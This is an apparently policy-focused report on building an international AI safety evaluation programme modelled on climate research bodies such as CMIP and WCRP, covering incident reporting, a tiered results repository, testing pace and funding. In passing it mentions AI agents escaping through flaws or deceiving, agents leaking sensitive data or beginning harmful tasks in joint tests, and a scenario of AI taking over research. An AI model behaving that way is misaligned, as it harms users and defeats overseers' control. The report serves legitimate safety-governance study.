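Verification can reveal little because it usually confirms a claim that one side has already made. If a company declares how much computing power it used, a method for checking the figure need not reveal anything else about the model. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty let its members fly over each other's territory only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution, so every government knew in advance how much the others would see. A state might still build a secret weakness into a verification system to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in public and paying people to find flaws.

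Protocols are less risky because they mostly record what all the parties already know. The remaining risk is political. Bucknall and colleagues point out that states and companies have long used international standards to advance their own interests.

Evaluation research can help people develop dangerous abilities in models, even though measuring a model does not itself improve it. A tester who wants to know how much harm a model could do has to find ways to get its best performance, and others can use those methods too. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the same instruction into products. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants to develop that ability a way to measure progress.

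The analysis is useful, but its areas are very broad. An evaluation such as a test for biased answers reveals no military secrets, as Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge, while a protocol such as a detailed standard for guarding a company's weights might reveal quite a lot. The four questions are therefore a better guide than the ranking when a programme is deciding on a particular project. Bucknall and colleagues also chose not to compare the benefits of cooperation, and the easiest areas to share may not be the ones where sharing would prevent the most harm. For instance, a method for verifying computing power matters most if governments agree to limit it.

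### An easy case and a hard one

A common form for reporting AI incidents should be an easy case. American and Chinese officials would agree on what counts as an incident and how to grade its severity, and each government would use the form at home. The form would not make any model more capable or help either country overtake the other. Neither side would have to reveal an actual incident, and there would be no shared software that could hide a back door. The officials might argue over definitions, because a narrow one would spare their own companies some reports. But they would risk very little by trying, and researchers could eventually compare the number of escapes or deceptions in the two countries.

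Sharing incident reports gets harder once they describe real flaws. A rival who reads that an AI agent broke out through a particular flaw learns where to attack every company that has not repaired it. The governments could exchange monthly totals immediately and withhold the technical details until the flaw was repaired, unless it threatened both of them.

A joint test of whether AI models could shut down an electricity grid is much harder. All four questions give a worrying answer:

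- Developers might train models to do better on the test, which would make the models more capable attackers.
- The country with the better methods for getting results out of a model would have to reveal them or run a weaker test.
- A realistic test would require knowledge of real control systems, including their faults.
- The testers might need special access to each other's models and computers, which either side could abuse.

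The two countries could use an invented grid instead, which would protect the real ones but make the results less informative. They could also run separate secret tests and tell each other only whether a model had passed an agreed threshold. Each would then have to trust the other's testers, and either might suspect the other of bluffing.

What can be shared depends on the partners. Allies such as Britain and the United States mind less if a partner gains from the work, and they already have rules for sharing secrets. A coordinating programme open to every country could manage the incident form, but it would probably have to leave the grid test to smaller groups.

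### The United States and China

Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers already write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign authors.

Their governments have done much less. They held an official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) gives a hopeful account, crediting the meeting with a more pragmatic treatment of AI.

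The United States and China have each been gathering partners. Tanner and colleagues describe Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of computer chips, AI technology and rare earths, which had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and hopes to host in Shanghai.

Neither group exists mainly to share safety research, and a country that joins one can still share research elsewhere. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June and signed a French declaration on AI safety in November. The groups do more harm indirectly, by encouraging officials to see any exchange of technical knowledge as a gain for the other side.

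A split in testing would affect safety research more directly. In July a Chinese government institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, invited organisations around the world to pool their evaluation methods and test collections. The Network, which does not include China, does similar work. If each camp developed its own tests, nobody could compare a Chinese model's results with an American one's. An archive that lacked either country would also leave out a large part of the field. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to figures from a United Nations scientific panel that Tanner and colleagues cite.

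Having separate Chinese and Western archives would be less of a problem if both used the same format. The Earth System Grid Federation is itself a network of national archives, and researchers can combine their contents because the archives share variable definitions, such as "tas" for near-surface air temperature. Bucknall and colleagues consider common protocols one of the easier things for rivals to agree on. The Chinese and Western archives could start with a standard record for each test, containing the exact model version, the settings, the prompts, the replies and the instructions to the grader. Each side would still decide which records to release.

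### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, who issued the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The governments and companies that signed it agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared repository that anyone can use (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The repository could include test tools, methods for attacking safeguards, risk assessments and the results of stress tests.

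They also want to share news of serious incidents more quickly, including early signs of trouble. The wording here is much more cautious, with signatories agreeing that they "recognize the value" of stronger reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. This caution fits the risks, because a company reveals more by reporting its own accident than by publishing a method. Verification, the other area that Bucknall and colleagues consider less difficult, comes up only briefly. The Dutch government's text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include it among the urgent needs, but the Canadian government's version omits it from the same sentence.

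The lists of signatories also differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists, as of 9 November, six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway). It also lists four civil-society groups and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and notes that others may still sign. A day later the Government of the Netherlands listed nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies. Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026) reports that the Élysée's list that same day had twelve countries, including Kenya. It also reports that Britain and Japan attended the meeting without signing, so it is unclear whether those two had signed by 10 November.

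The most important absences include the United States and China, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign either, although all three made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Governments have been inconsistent about which declarations they support. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that in September leaders from more than twenty countries, not including France, called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI.

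CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The signatories set no common limit on acceptable risk and no penalty for breaking a promise. Developers agree to support independent testing only "where appropriate" and in line with what they already do.

The lack of penalties is a serious weakness if the aim is to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. It matters less for an archive, since CMIP has no penalties either. The repository also has practical problems, because the declaration gives it no deadline, no budget and no organisation to run it. The declaration does not define "non-sensitive" either, so each company can presumably decide which findings to keep back. The signatories see a role for the Network in making test results easier to compare, and it would be a sensible choice to design the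 format. Independent testers could also add results for released models from companies that have not signed.

### A repository with three tiers

A repository could have three tiers with different access rules. Excluding all dangerous material would leave out much of what researchers need, but publishing everything would be reckless.

| Tier | Who can use it | What it might contain | What science loses |
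|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Methods, software, scores, old test questions, small models with harmless faults | Some of the most important findings are missing |
| Restricted | Approved researchers, on a secure computer | Most transcripts, current test questions, models with more serious faults | Work starts later, and fewer people check it |
| Closed | Named staff of governments and companies | Working attacks, security holes still open, tests involving weapons | Outsiders cannot repeat or correct the work |

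The public tier would do the most for research because anyone could use it. But it could mislead people if companies withheld their worst results. Suppose a company runs ten tests and publishes the seven in which its model did well, with an average failure rate of 4%. It withholds the other three as sensitive, and their average failure rate is 30%. The average across all ten is almost 12%, about three times the published figure.

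Medicine had a similar problem with drug trials that nobody published. Since 2005 leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before they enrol the first patient, so that others can at least see when a result is missing. The repository could likewise give every test a public entry before it begins, with the name of the model, the subject and the date. If the results later went into a higher tier, the repository would note that in the entry. This would not reveal the dangerous details, although companies might object to listing models they had not yet announced.

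The restricted tier could copy the way national statistics offices let researchers study tax and health records. An approved researcher works on the office's secure computer, and staff check the results before releasing them. This would let outsiders regrade an AI company's transcripts without taking copies, and would keep current test questions out of future models' training data.

Requiring approval would cause delays and reduce the number of users. If approval took three months, a study of the newest model could be out of date before it began. Somebody would also have to decide whom to trust, and well-known universities would probably get approval more easily than a new group in a poorer country.

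The restricted tier would also divide researchers by nationality. Bucknall and colleagues explain that academics who work with researchers in a rival country may have to check them against sanctions lists and the work against lists of controlled technology. American export controls generally do not apply to information that anyone can obtain. Sharing a public transcript with a Chinese reader would therefore raise few legal problems, but sharing the same transcript through the restricted tier might require a licence. A programme that wanted both the United States and China to take part would have a strong reason to make as much public as it safely could.

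In the closed tier, companies and governments could warn each other about attacks that still work. The United States has begun to build something similar for software. Tanner and colleagues report that the Treasury is also to set up a clearinghouse under the June order on early access to models, where companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate finding and fixing security holes.

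This closed tier would protect people but do little for science. If the group misread a result, nobody outside could point out the mistake, and other researchers might spend months rediscovering what the group already knew. The same few specialists would also have to test models, share warnings and judge each other's work.

Secrecy would do less damage if it had a time limit. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security holes, normally gives a software maker 90 days to repair one before publishing the details. The repository could move an attack to the public tier soon after the company had blocked it and others had checked that their own models could resist it. An open-weight model is harder to protect because nobody can recall copies already downloaded. An attack on such a model might have to stay closed until hardly anyone used it, and knowledge about making a biological weapon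 might have to stay closed permanently.

Whoever assigned the tiers would have a lot of power over what other researchers could learn. If companies did it themselves, they would be tempted to put every bad score in the closed tier. A small panel with members from outside the companies could review their choices using Bucknall and colleagues' four questions and a fifth about whether publication would spoil a test. A company that wanted secrecy would have to tell the panel what harm it expected and when the danger was likely to pass. The panel would need to read the dangerous material to judge the claim, so its members would need security clearance or something similar. That would be difficult to arrange if the panel had both American and Chinese members, so the two countries might have to review their own closed material separately.

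## Keeping pace with new AI models

Joint tests, outside auditors and panels that review secrets take time to arrange. Climate scientists can usually wait because a climate model stays in use for years, but an AI company may replace its model before a committee has agreed on how to test it.

### The climate timetable

Each phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) takes most of a decade. The organisers published the design of the sixth phase in 2016. Most modelling centres released their main results in 2019 and 2020, and the IPCC report that relied on them came out in August 2021. The design of the seventh phase appeared nine years after that of the sixth. The main dates for the seventh phase so far come from Dunne and colleagues, CMIP (2025) and CMIP's updates to modelling groups (2026).

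| Date | Step in CMIP7 |
|---|---|
| 2020 | WMO agrees to a CMIP project office with full-time staff |
| 2022 | The European Space Agency becomes the office's host |
| November 2024 | First version of the list of data that centres should save |
| October 2025 | Publication of the design |
| April 2026 | Input data complete for the high and very low emissions paths |
| 4 June 2026 | The archive is ready to receive results |

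Some of the recent delays came from the inputs and software that all the centres share. In February 2026 the organisers replaced the file of historical ozone levels because it did not join up with the pre-industrial one. The new file contained about 10% more ozone, and CMIP's leaders asked centres to rerun any simulations that had used the old one, if they could. In April the organisers replaced two emissions files in which the figures for burning vegetation were all zero. The archive was due to open on 11 May, but its managers postponed the opening to 1 June and announced that it was ready on 4 June.

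A few weeks matter because the next IPCC report has a deadline. The ISIMIP project uses climate simulations to estimate effects on people and nature. In April, its coordinators told the centres that they had "not yet given up the hope" of finishing in time, and asked for any completed runs so that they could start preparing. The same month, according to WCRP, CMIP's leaders told the Joint Scientific Committee that researchers feared peer review was too slow to fit between the release of CMIP data and the IPCC's deadline. Because the committee does not run the journals, it could do little more than agree to work on a public statement about the problem.

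The committee has one main session a year. In 2026 it comprised three online meetings of three hours each and two closed meetings, and another session is planned for the last quarter. WCRP's current strategy covers ten years. Even the Lighthouse Activities are slow by the standards of AI. The Global Precipitation Experiment will have taken about eight years to go from first discussion to its main campaigns.

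### The AI timetable

Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). CMIP's archive opened 24 days late, and Google could release one or two new models in that time at its recent pace.

Segreto's *The Release Clock* counted the flagship models of seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The average gap between releases was 29 days in 2024, 14 days in 2025 and 8 days in the first half of 2026.

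Counting releases exaggerates the pace, because many new models are only slightly better than the last. Neon scored one point more than Google's previous model on Artificial Analysis's main index. It improved more on cost and speed, with each task costing about 17% less and taking about 40% less time.

But abilities can also change quickly. In March 2026 ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that requires AI systems to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. People could solve all the games, while frontier models scored under 1%. By November ARC Prize had verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with a set-up adapted to the company's models, and 70.3% with the standard one. A committee that met in April could reasonably have expected the test to be useful for years, but by its next meeting the best model would have had little room left to improve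 on it.

ARC-AGI-3 does not measure safety, but tests of dangerous abilities can become too easy in the same way. Once every new model passes, the test no longer shows which models are more dangerous.

### How old the tested models were

The second exercise of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science shows how far joint testing can fall behind new models. The institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, drawing on lessons from their first exercise in November 2024. Late November is therefore a reasonable starting date, although some planning may have begun earlier. The institutes presented a summary in Paris on 11 February 2025, but the full report that Japan AISI links to dates from June 2025, about 200 days after the start.

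For the gap between frontier models, we can use the records kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index. New models set records on 12 September 2024, 17 December 2024, 31 March 2025 and 16 April 2025. The gaps were 96, 104 and 16 days, an average of 72. If each record counts as a new generation, the delay was:

200 days ÷ 72 days per generation ≈ 2.8 generations

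Frontier models therefore advanced by nearly three generations between the design of the exercise and the full report. The summary took about 80 days, roughly the length of one generation.

The tested models were not new at the start, either. Google had released one of them, Gemma 2, in June 2024, about 350 days before the full report, or 4.9 generations at 72 days each. The actual count is five, counting the four records above and the one OpenAI set with o3-pro in June 2025. Gemma 2 was also fairly small and had never been at the frontier, so it was even further behind the strongest models than its age suggests. It was a year and a half old when Vij and colleagues published the results as a research paper in January 2026.

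The answer depends on what counts as a generation. At Segreto's figure of one flagship model every 8 days, 25 would come out in 200 days, many of them minor updates. Measuring the models' ability instead avoids this problem. Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or nearly 8 points in 200 days, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A similar exercise today would face much the same delay. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If the institutes chose the best open-weight model and again took 200 days, their report would describe abilities that the best closed models had reached more than ten months earlier.

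By the same method, CMIP7 hardly falls behind. Its organisers took 19 months to go from the first data list to a working archive, which is less than a fifth of the nine years between the designs of the last two phases.

### What ages and what lasts

Scores and rankings go out of date fastest, followed by test questions, which become too easy or end up in the training data of new models. Some advice on testing also goes out of date. Doubling the agents' text limit made little difference in the third exercise, but UK AISI warned that this might not be true of more capable models, so a tester who relied on the finding could underestimate a new model.

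A good format for recording results can last much longer. On one of Artificial Analysis's tests, Neon scored 33.4% at its "high" effort setting but only 28.0% at the next higher setting. If the setting weren't recorded, nobody could interpret either score a year later. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6.2 Astra show the same problem.

Statistical practice needs little updating for new models. The third exercise gave each model 156 tasks per language, so a difference of two percentage points meant only about three tasks. The full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), therefore gives more weight to patterns of behaviour than to small differences in scores. A test of the same size will need the same caution in 2030 for any model.

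Testing software can also be reused if somebody maintains it. For the third exercise, the institutes adapted tasks from public tests and translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools for the agents to use. They could give these to another model without translating them again, although they would eventually need harder tasks.

The people who run the tests may be the most valuable part. Vij and colleagues list 46 contributors to the second exercise, 33 of whom are also listed for the third. They brought lessons to the third exercise, which used two automated graders instead of one and kept their verdicts on a separate sheet to avoid influencing the human graders.

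### The Assessment Fast Track

CMIP's organisers have tried to become faster, partly by creating the Assessment Fast Track, a short list of the experiments that the IPCC and other users need soonest. The organisers picked these from existing comparison projects, so that the other experiments no longer have to fit the same timetable.

The long consultation over which data to save was for the Fast Track. Projects with later deadlines will follow a simpler procedure. They will choose variables from a central register and send their requests to the centres, and the organisers will check only technical requirements.

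The Fast Track moves the most useful simulations to the front of the queue, which helps when a centre has limited computer time, but it does not make them run faster. It also could not prevent the delays of 2026, when even urgent experiments had to wait for correct input data and a working archive.

### The Rapid Evaluation Framework

The other remedy is the Rapid Evaluation Framework, software that automatically checks climate models. Researchers had already written several packages that compare a model with observations or calculate standard measures of its behaviour. The framework runs a selection of these packages on newly published model output and puts the results on a public website. Users can see how a model performs without downloading its data and running each package themselves.

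The software can only do this if the output follows the agreed format, so CMIP gives centres a quality checklist. WCRP reports that by April 2026 CMIP had launched the framework, with a dashboard and advice on using it. WCRP was also turning the team behind it into a permanent panel, which should help the framework outlast CMIP7.

CMIP hopes eventually to replace its separate phases with a continuous service that updates the input data regularly. Dunne and colleagues say that neither individual centres nor national and international bodies yet have everything this would require. Most of the people involved depend on national research grants, which end after a few years and may be directed at other priorities.

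### An AI version

An AI fast track could be a short set of tests for every new frontier model, completed within days of its release. Longer studies, such as those on how a bad tendency arises in training, could keep their own timetables. Advice from France's evaluation institute, summarised by UK AISI, would help in choosing the tests. The institute advises testers to ask first what decision their work will inform and which results would change it, then to start with light tests and go deeper if these find something.

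A model like Neon might need only the light tests, because it is hardly more capable than the model before it. It should still undergo them, since new training can make a model behave worse without making it more capable.

To run the light tests automatically, a programme would need:

- access to each model by its release date, under an agreement signed beforehand;
- a stock of unpublished questions, with people to write new ones;
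- an automated grader with a known error rate;
- a standard record of the model's version, the settings and the replies.

In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, announced a platform that will grade models in selected areas using data it keeps private (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Artificial Analysis published its scores for Neon on the day of the release, so a team with its tests and software ready can keep up with AI companies. But Artificial Analysis mainly measures how capable, fast and expensive models are, and safety is harder to grade.

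Automated grading is the weakest part, because its reliability varies between languages. In the third exercise, Seah and colleagues found that one grader disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. In one case a grader recognised that the agent had begun a harmful task and still classified its behaviour as an outright refusal.

People therefore have to check the grades, which takes time. The main fraud and data-leak tests in the third exercise produced 156 × 9 × 2 = 2,808 records, one for each combination of task, language and model. At ten minutes per record, checking them all would take one person 468 hours. Checking one in ten would take about 47 hours, or roughly five hours per language, which nine small teams could manage in a day. The teams would notice if the grader failed badly on the new model, but could easily miss a small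 change in its error rate.

A quick result would have to be provisional. The programme could publish the automated scores first, mark them as unchecked, and correct them after people had read the sample. But a false alarm about an AI model could drive away its developer's customers, so companies would probably insist on seeing the scores before publication.

### Whether a programme would come too late

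Some researchers expect AI to change so much in the next few years that a new international programme would miss the most important period. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. If something like this happens, companies and governments will make their most dangerous decisions before a new programme is fully operating.

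CMIP's history supports this worry. After WMO agreed to a project office, it took about two years to set one up at the European Space Agency, even though WCRP was already four decades old. A new AI body would also need members, rules and a host, and creating it would take up the time of safety specialists, who are scarce. If only a year or two remains, they should probably spend it testing and controlling models instead of setting up a new body.

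The argument depends heavily on the forecast. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That is a more demanding milestone, and many of the researchers would probably give an earlier date now. Still, a programme founded in 2027 would have time to be useful if the faster forecasts were wrong by even five years.

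Even if the faster forecasts are right, people can work together quickly only if they have made some arrangements in advance. The Network's second exercise produced initial results within three months of the first, partly because the institutes already knew each other. Agreeing on software and prompts at the start also saved time, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported. In an emergency, governments would have even less time to negotiate access to a model or argue about the wording of a test.

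OpenAI and Anthropic are a partial counterexample. They tested each other's models in 2025 without an international programme, but they did not use common tests.

A standing organisation does not guarantee speed either. The Network timed its first three exercises to meetings in San Francisco, Paris and Vancouver. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirm this for the first and third. Adan and colleagues found no fourth exercise.

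The Singaporean and South Korean institutes did continue on a smaller scale. The third exercise had shown that agents may mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is trying to trick them. The two institutes followed this up by testing agents on 12 routine office and web tasks, such as preparing for a new employee, and published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* in June 2026. Although they could combine test scenarios, software and grading rules that each had already developed, the paper came out eleven months after the third exercise.

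The prospect of rapid change is therefore a strong argument against starting a large new organisation, and a weaker one against giving the Network a permanent testing team. The team could not wait for a yearly committee meeting each time a company released a model, so the committee could choose the tests and publication rules once a year and let the staff run the tests on any new model without asking again.

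## Which governments and bodies would sponsor and pay for it

A permanent testing team would need an employer, an office and a bank account, which a committee of volunteers does not have. WCRP's sponsors provide all three, as well as a way to reach governments. AI safety research has no such sponsor yet, although several organisations could try to become one.

### What sponsors provide

WCRP's legal basis is a 1993 agreement between WMO, ICSU (now part of the International Science Council) and IOC (UNESCO's ocean commission), the *Agreement Between the World Meteorological Organization, the International Council of Scientific Unions*. It gives the Joint Scientific Committee its task, provides for a supporting staff, and sets up a special account, the Joint Climate Research Fund. WMO's secretary-general runs the account under WMO's financial rules, with an external audit. WMO can employ WCRP's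 staff, receive its grants and house it in Geneva, so WCRP doesn't need to be a legal entity itself.

The agreement also protects the programme from quarrels between sponsors. If they can't agree on new committee members, the existing committee carries on for another year. A sponsor that wants to end the agreement must give two years' notice.

WCRP can reach governments through WMO, which has more than 190 member states and territories. WCRP's representatives usually attend the UN climate conferences as part of WMO's delegation, although the cost normally limits them to one place, according to WCRP (2025). In 2025 the committee decided to seek a formal WMO mandate for the input data that CMIP's modelling centres share, hoping this would bring steady funding. The International Science Council offers access through scientific unions and national academies. It gives no money directly, but WCRP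 can approach the council's members country by country.

A host also makes demands. *WCRP Income Strategy* (Stammer and Cleugh, 2021) explains that the Geneva staff must help with WMO's own budgets and meetings. WMO must also check the reputation of any company or foundation before WCRP works with it, even if another institution handles the money. Many people at the committee's April 2026 session found this procedure too burdensome, and WCRP reports that the secretariat agreed to look for a simpler one for small sums. WCRP also relies on WMO's finance system, and in May 2025 it could not say how much it had spent so far that year because the new system was not fully working.

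An AI programme would need checks at least as strict, since its richest potential donors are the companies whose models it would test.

### From equal shares to one main payer

The three sponsors were supposed to contribute equally. If their governing bodies approved different amounts, each owed the lowest amount. For example, if one sponsor approved 500,000 Swiss francs, another 300,000 and the third 23,000, each would owe 23,000, and the fund would receive 69,000 instead of 823,000. The rule is fair, but it lets the poorest or least interested sponsor set the budget.

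An exception allows any sponsor to give more without waiting for the others, and WCRP came to depend on it. Slingo and colleagues report that the sponsors paid equally in the early years. WMO then increased its contribution, the other two couldn't match the increase, and by 2017 WMO provided over 80% of the fund. The panel called the shrinking support for WCRP's staff "untenable".

Even WMO's direct support had fallen. Stammer and Cleugh, then the committee's chair and vice-chair, estimated in 2021 that it was about 30% of its level in the early 2000s and before, and that the ocean commission's was about 20%.

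WCRP filled part of the gap with a grant from the US Global Change Research Program, which coordinates the American government's climate research. The table compares the income in WCRP's *Budget and Expenditure* (2022) with two forecasts for 2026 in its *Financial Landscape And Opportunities* (2025). Amounts are in thousands of Swiss francs.

| Source | 2022 budget | 2026, best case | 2026, worst case |
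|---|---|---|---|
| WMO | 325 | 320 | 208 |
| UNESCO's ocean commission | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| United States grant | 222 | 457 | 0 |
| Other national contributions | 160 | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 730 | 950 | 381 |

The American grant made up 30% of the income in the 2022 budget and would have made up 48% in the best case for 2026. No other country gave nearly as much. Canada's grant for 2022, for example, was $11,183, according to National Research Council Canada's *Grants to International Affiliations*.

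In April 2026 WCRP confirmed that it had lost the American grant and that WMO was also giving less. Under the 1993 agreement, sponsors must give two years' notice before leaving, but this did not protect the grant because the United States was a donor and not a sponsor. The rule does not protect sponsors' contributions either, since a sponsor can stay in the agreement and pay very little, as the ocean commission does.

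### What the cuts did

Requests from WCRP's activities for 2026 totalled CHF 1.24 million. In the worst case for income, CHF 307,000 would be left for them after a few unavoidable expenses, or about 25% of the requests. The committee's finance group added CHF 163,000 from the reserve, raising the total to CHF 470,000, or about 38%.

A typical core project received about CHF 40,000 for the year, and a typical Lighthouse Activity CHF 15,000. These sums can pay for some meeting travel but not for a staff member. The committee moved its own 2026 session online and cut nearly all secretariat travel. Some members thought the programme was spreading its money over too many activities, since the number of budget lines had doubled in six to eight years. Others replied that even a small grant can bring in scientists from poorer countries who would otherwise not take part.

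The pressure on WCRP's budget eased somewhat in 2026. Its reserve was about CHF 260,000 larger than it had estimated, New Zealand offered money, and the committee increased the projects' share of the 2027 budget. WCRP is also looking for donors among foundations and financial firms, and has begun talks with the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity.

The sponsors can't easily make up the loss, because they are short of money too. Many countries have been slow to pay their dues to WMO. At the end of June 2026, its general fund had enough cash for just over two months, and unpaid dues were CHF 24.1 million higher than a year earlier, according to WMO (2026). The ocean commission's two-year spending plan is $16.2 million, 23% below the previous one, according to IOC's *Update on the Programme & Budget 2026-2027*.

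### The full cost of coordination

None of these budgets includes the permanent staff's salaries. The 2026 budget includes CHF 20,000 for temporary staffing, all of it to maintain the website. WMO pays the Geneva staff separately. In 2021 it was paying for four posts, which cost about CHF 1.2 million a year including travel and running costs. Universities and research institutes paid for a few more people, and for the time the chair and vice-chair spent on the programme.

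The project offices cost more than the secretariat. Their funders in 2021 included NASA, the European Space Agency and the German Aerospace Center. Stammer and Cleugh estimated the offices' income at about CHF 3.7 million that year. Contributions from WMO, the other sponsors and national donors brought WCRP's total income to nearly CHF 6 million. The CHF 381,000 that alarmed the committee is only the part it can distribute, and coordination as a whole costs many times more.

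Coordination still costs very little compared with the research. *Review of the World Climate Research Programme* (Slingo, 2019), published in WMO's magazine, said that the IPCC's sixth assessment would draw on more than US$4 billion of nationally funded research. If that research took seven years and coordination cost CHF 6 million a year, coordination would cost about CHF 42 million in total, or roughly 1% of the research funding. The comparison is rough because Slingo does not break down the US$4 billion, and scientists would have done some of that research without WCRP.

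Governments could therefore coordinate AI safety research for very little money. But few people would defend such a small budget. A finance ministry loses little by cutting a grant of CHF 457,000, and the scientists who suffer from the cut are spread over dozens of countries. WCRP has survived largely because its offices and volunteers have many employers, so no single government can close it by withdrawing its money. An AI programme should copy this arrangement before it copies WCRP's committee structure.

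### The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science

The Network is the obvious candidate to sponsor a programme, because its members already test AI models together. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched it at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the founding statement but did not become members.

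The founding statement was scientifically ambitious, but the American think tank CSIS pointed out in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that it set no specific goals or ways of working. Under the statement, members "may" coordinate research, share resources and develop tests together. CSIS warned that cooperation would require staff time and possibly money from members, and advised them to agree on deliverables and deadlines.

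The Network narrowed its purpose when it changed its name. Its members had set out to advance the science of AI safety, but UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* now describes a focus on the science of evaluation. This focus suits a programme of joint tests but leaves little room for research on alignment or interpretability unless that research helps with measurement.

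Britain is the Network's coordinator for 2026. Neither the British institute nor the American one mentions a central staff or budget in its description of the Network. The technical staff belong to the national institutes, which can lend them for joint exercises. This arrangement is cheap and puts capable people on the work, but it also helps explain how a year could pass without a new exercise. Without a legal existence of its own, the Network would probably also have to ask a member to sign any contract with an AI company.

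The American position is the largest uncertainty. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) explains that the American institute takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it intends to keep advocating American interests in the Network. These aims give the United States a reason to stay, and CSIS had offered another, that common safety practices will mostly affect American companies. But the institute's aims also make it hard to imagine the Network inviting China.

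An American withdrawal would hurt the Network more than it hurt WCRP. American climate scientists can keep working with WCRP after their government cancels a grant. If the American institute left the Network, the other members would lose the partner with the closest official ties to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, though they could still test released models and make their own agreements with companies, as Britain has done.

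### The United Nations, the International Science Council and the OECD

The United Nations has the widest membership and includes both the United States and China. Its scientific panel on AI summarises evidence, so a research programme would need a different host. The most plausible host is the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology. It already writes technical standards for AI, and both states and companies can join. It could give a programme legal standing and issue contracts to its staff, much as the World Meteorological Organization does for the World Climate Research Programme.

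The World Meteorological Organization's members run weather services that employ thousands of scientists and depend on climate research, but the International Telecommunication Union's members are mostly ministries and regulators, and few of them have anyone who could test a frontier model. UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, but it is a weaker candidate because the United States has announced that it will leave at the end of 2026.

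The International Science Council could co-sponsor an AI safety programme, as it does the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP). In 2018 its members were 40 scientific unions and more than 140 national and regional organisations. Scientific bodies from both the United States and China belong to it. Its representative told WCRP's committee in April 2026 that the council could help with science diplomacy, fundraising and finding experts.

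The council would be a poor sole sponsor. It has little money and no staff to test models, and AI companies have no particular reason to listen to it. But scientists who join a committee through an academy don't have to represent their governments, so Chinese and American researchers could sit together when their officials would refuse to.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that does not include China, has a permanent staff, a stable legal form and years of work on AI policy. It published principles for AI in 2019 and keeps a public database of AI incidents. Since 2025 it has collected reports from companies on how they follow a voluntary code agreed by the G7 countries. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to report. CSIS criticises the code for requiring AI systems to be "robust" and "trustworthy" without defining either word technically. The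 OECD's AI staff work mainly on policy and statistics, so the organisation could run a programme's accounts and publications but would have to borrow testers for it.

### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

The 29 countries that signed up to China's proposal for this organisation in July 2026 include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony.

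The organisation's purpose is to promote international cooperation and the global governance of AI, which is much broader than safety research. AsiaOne mentions no scientific staff, budget or research plan. The organisation could get all three fairly quickly if China chose to pay, and Chinese companies would probably cooperate if their government asked. American companies are unlikely to show their models to a body headquartered in Shanghai, and their government might well forbid it.

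Unlike the Network, the organisation is being set up by treaty, so it should be able to employ people and own property once it is running. It also has many members from Africa and Asia, where researchers could supply tests in languages the Network has not covered.

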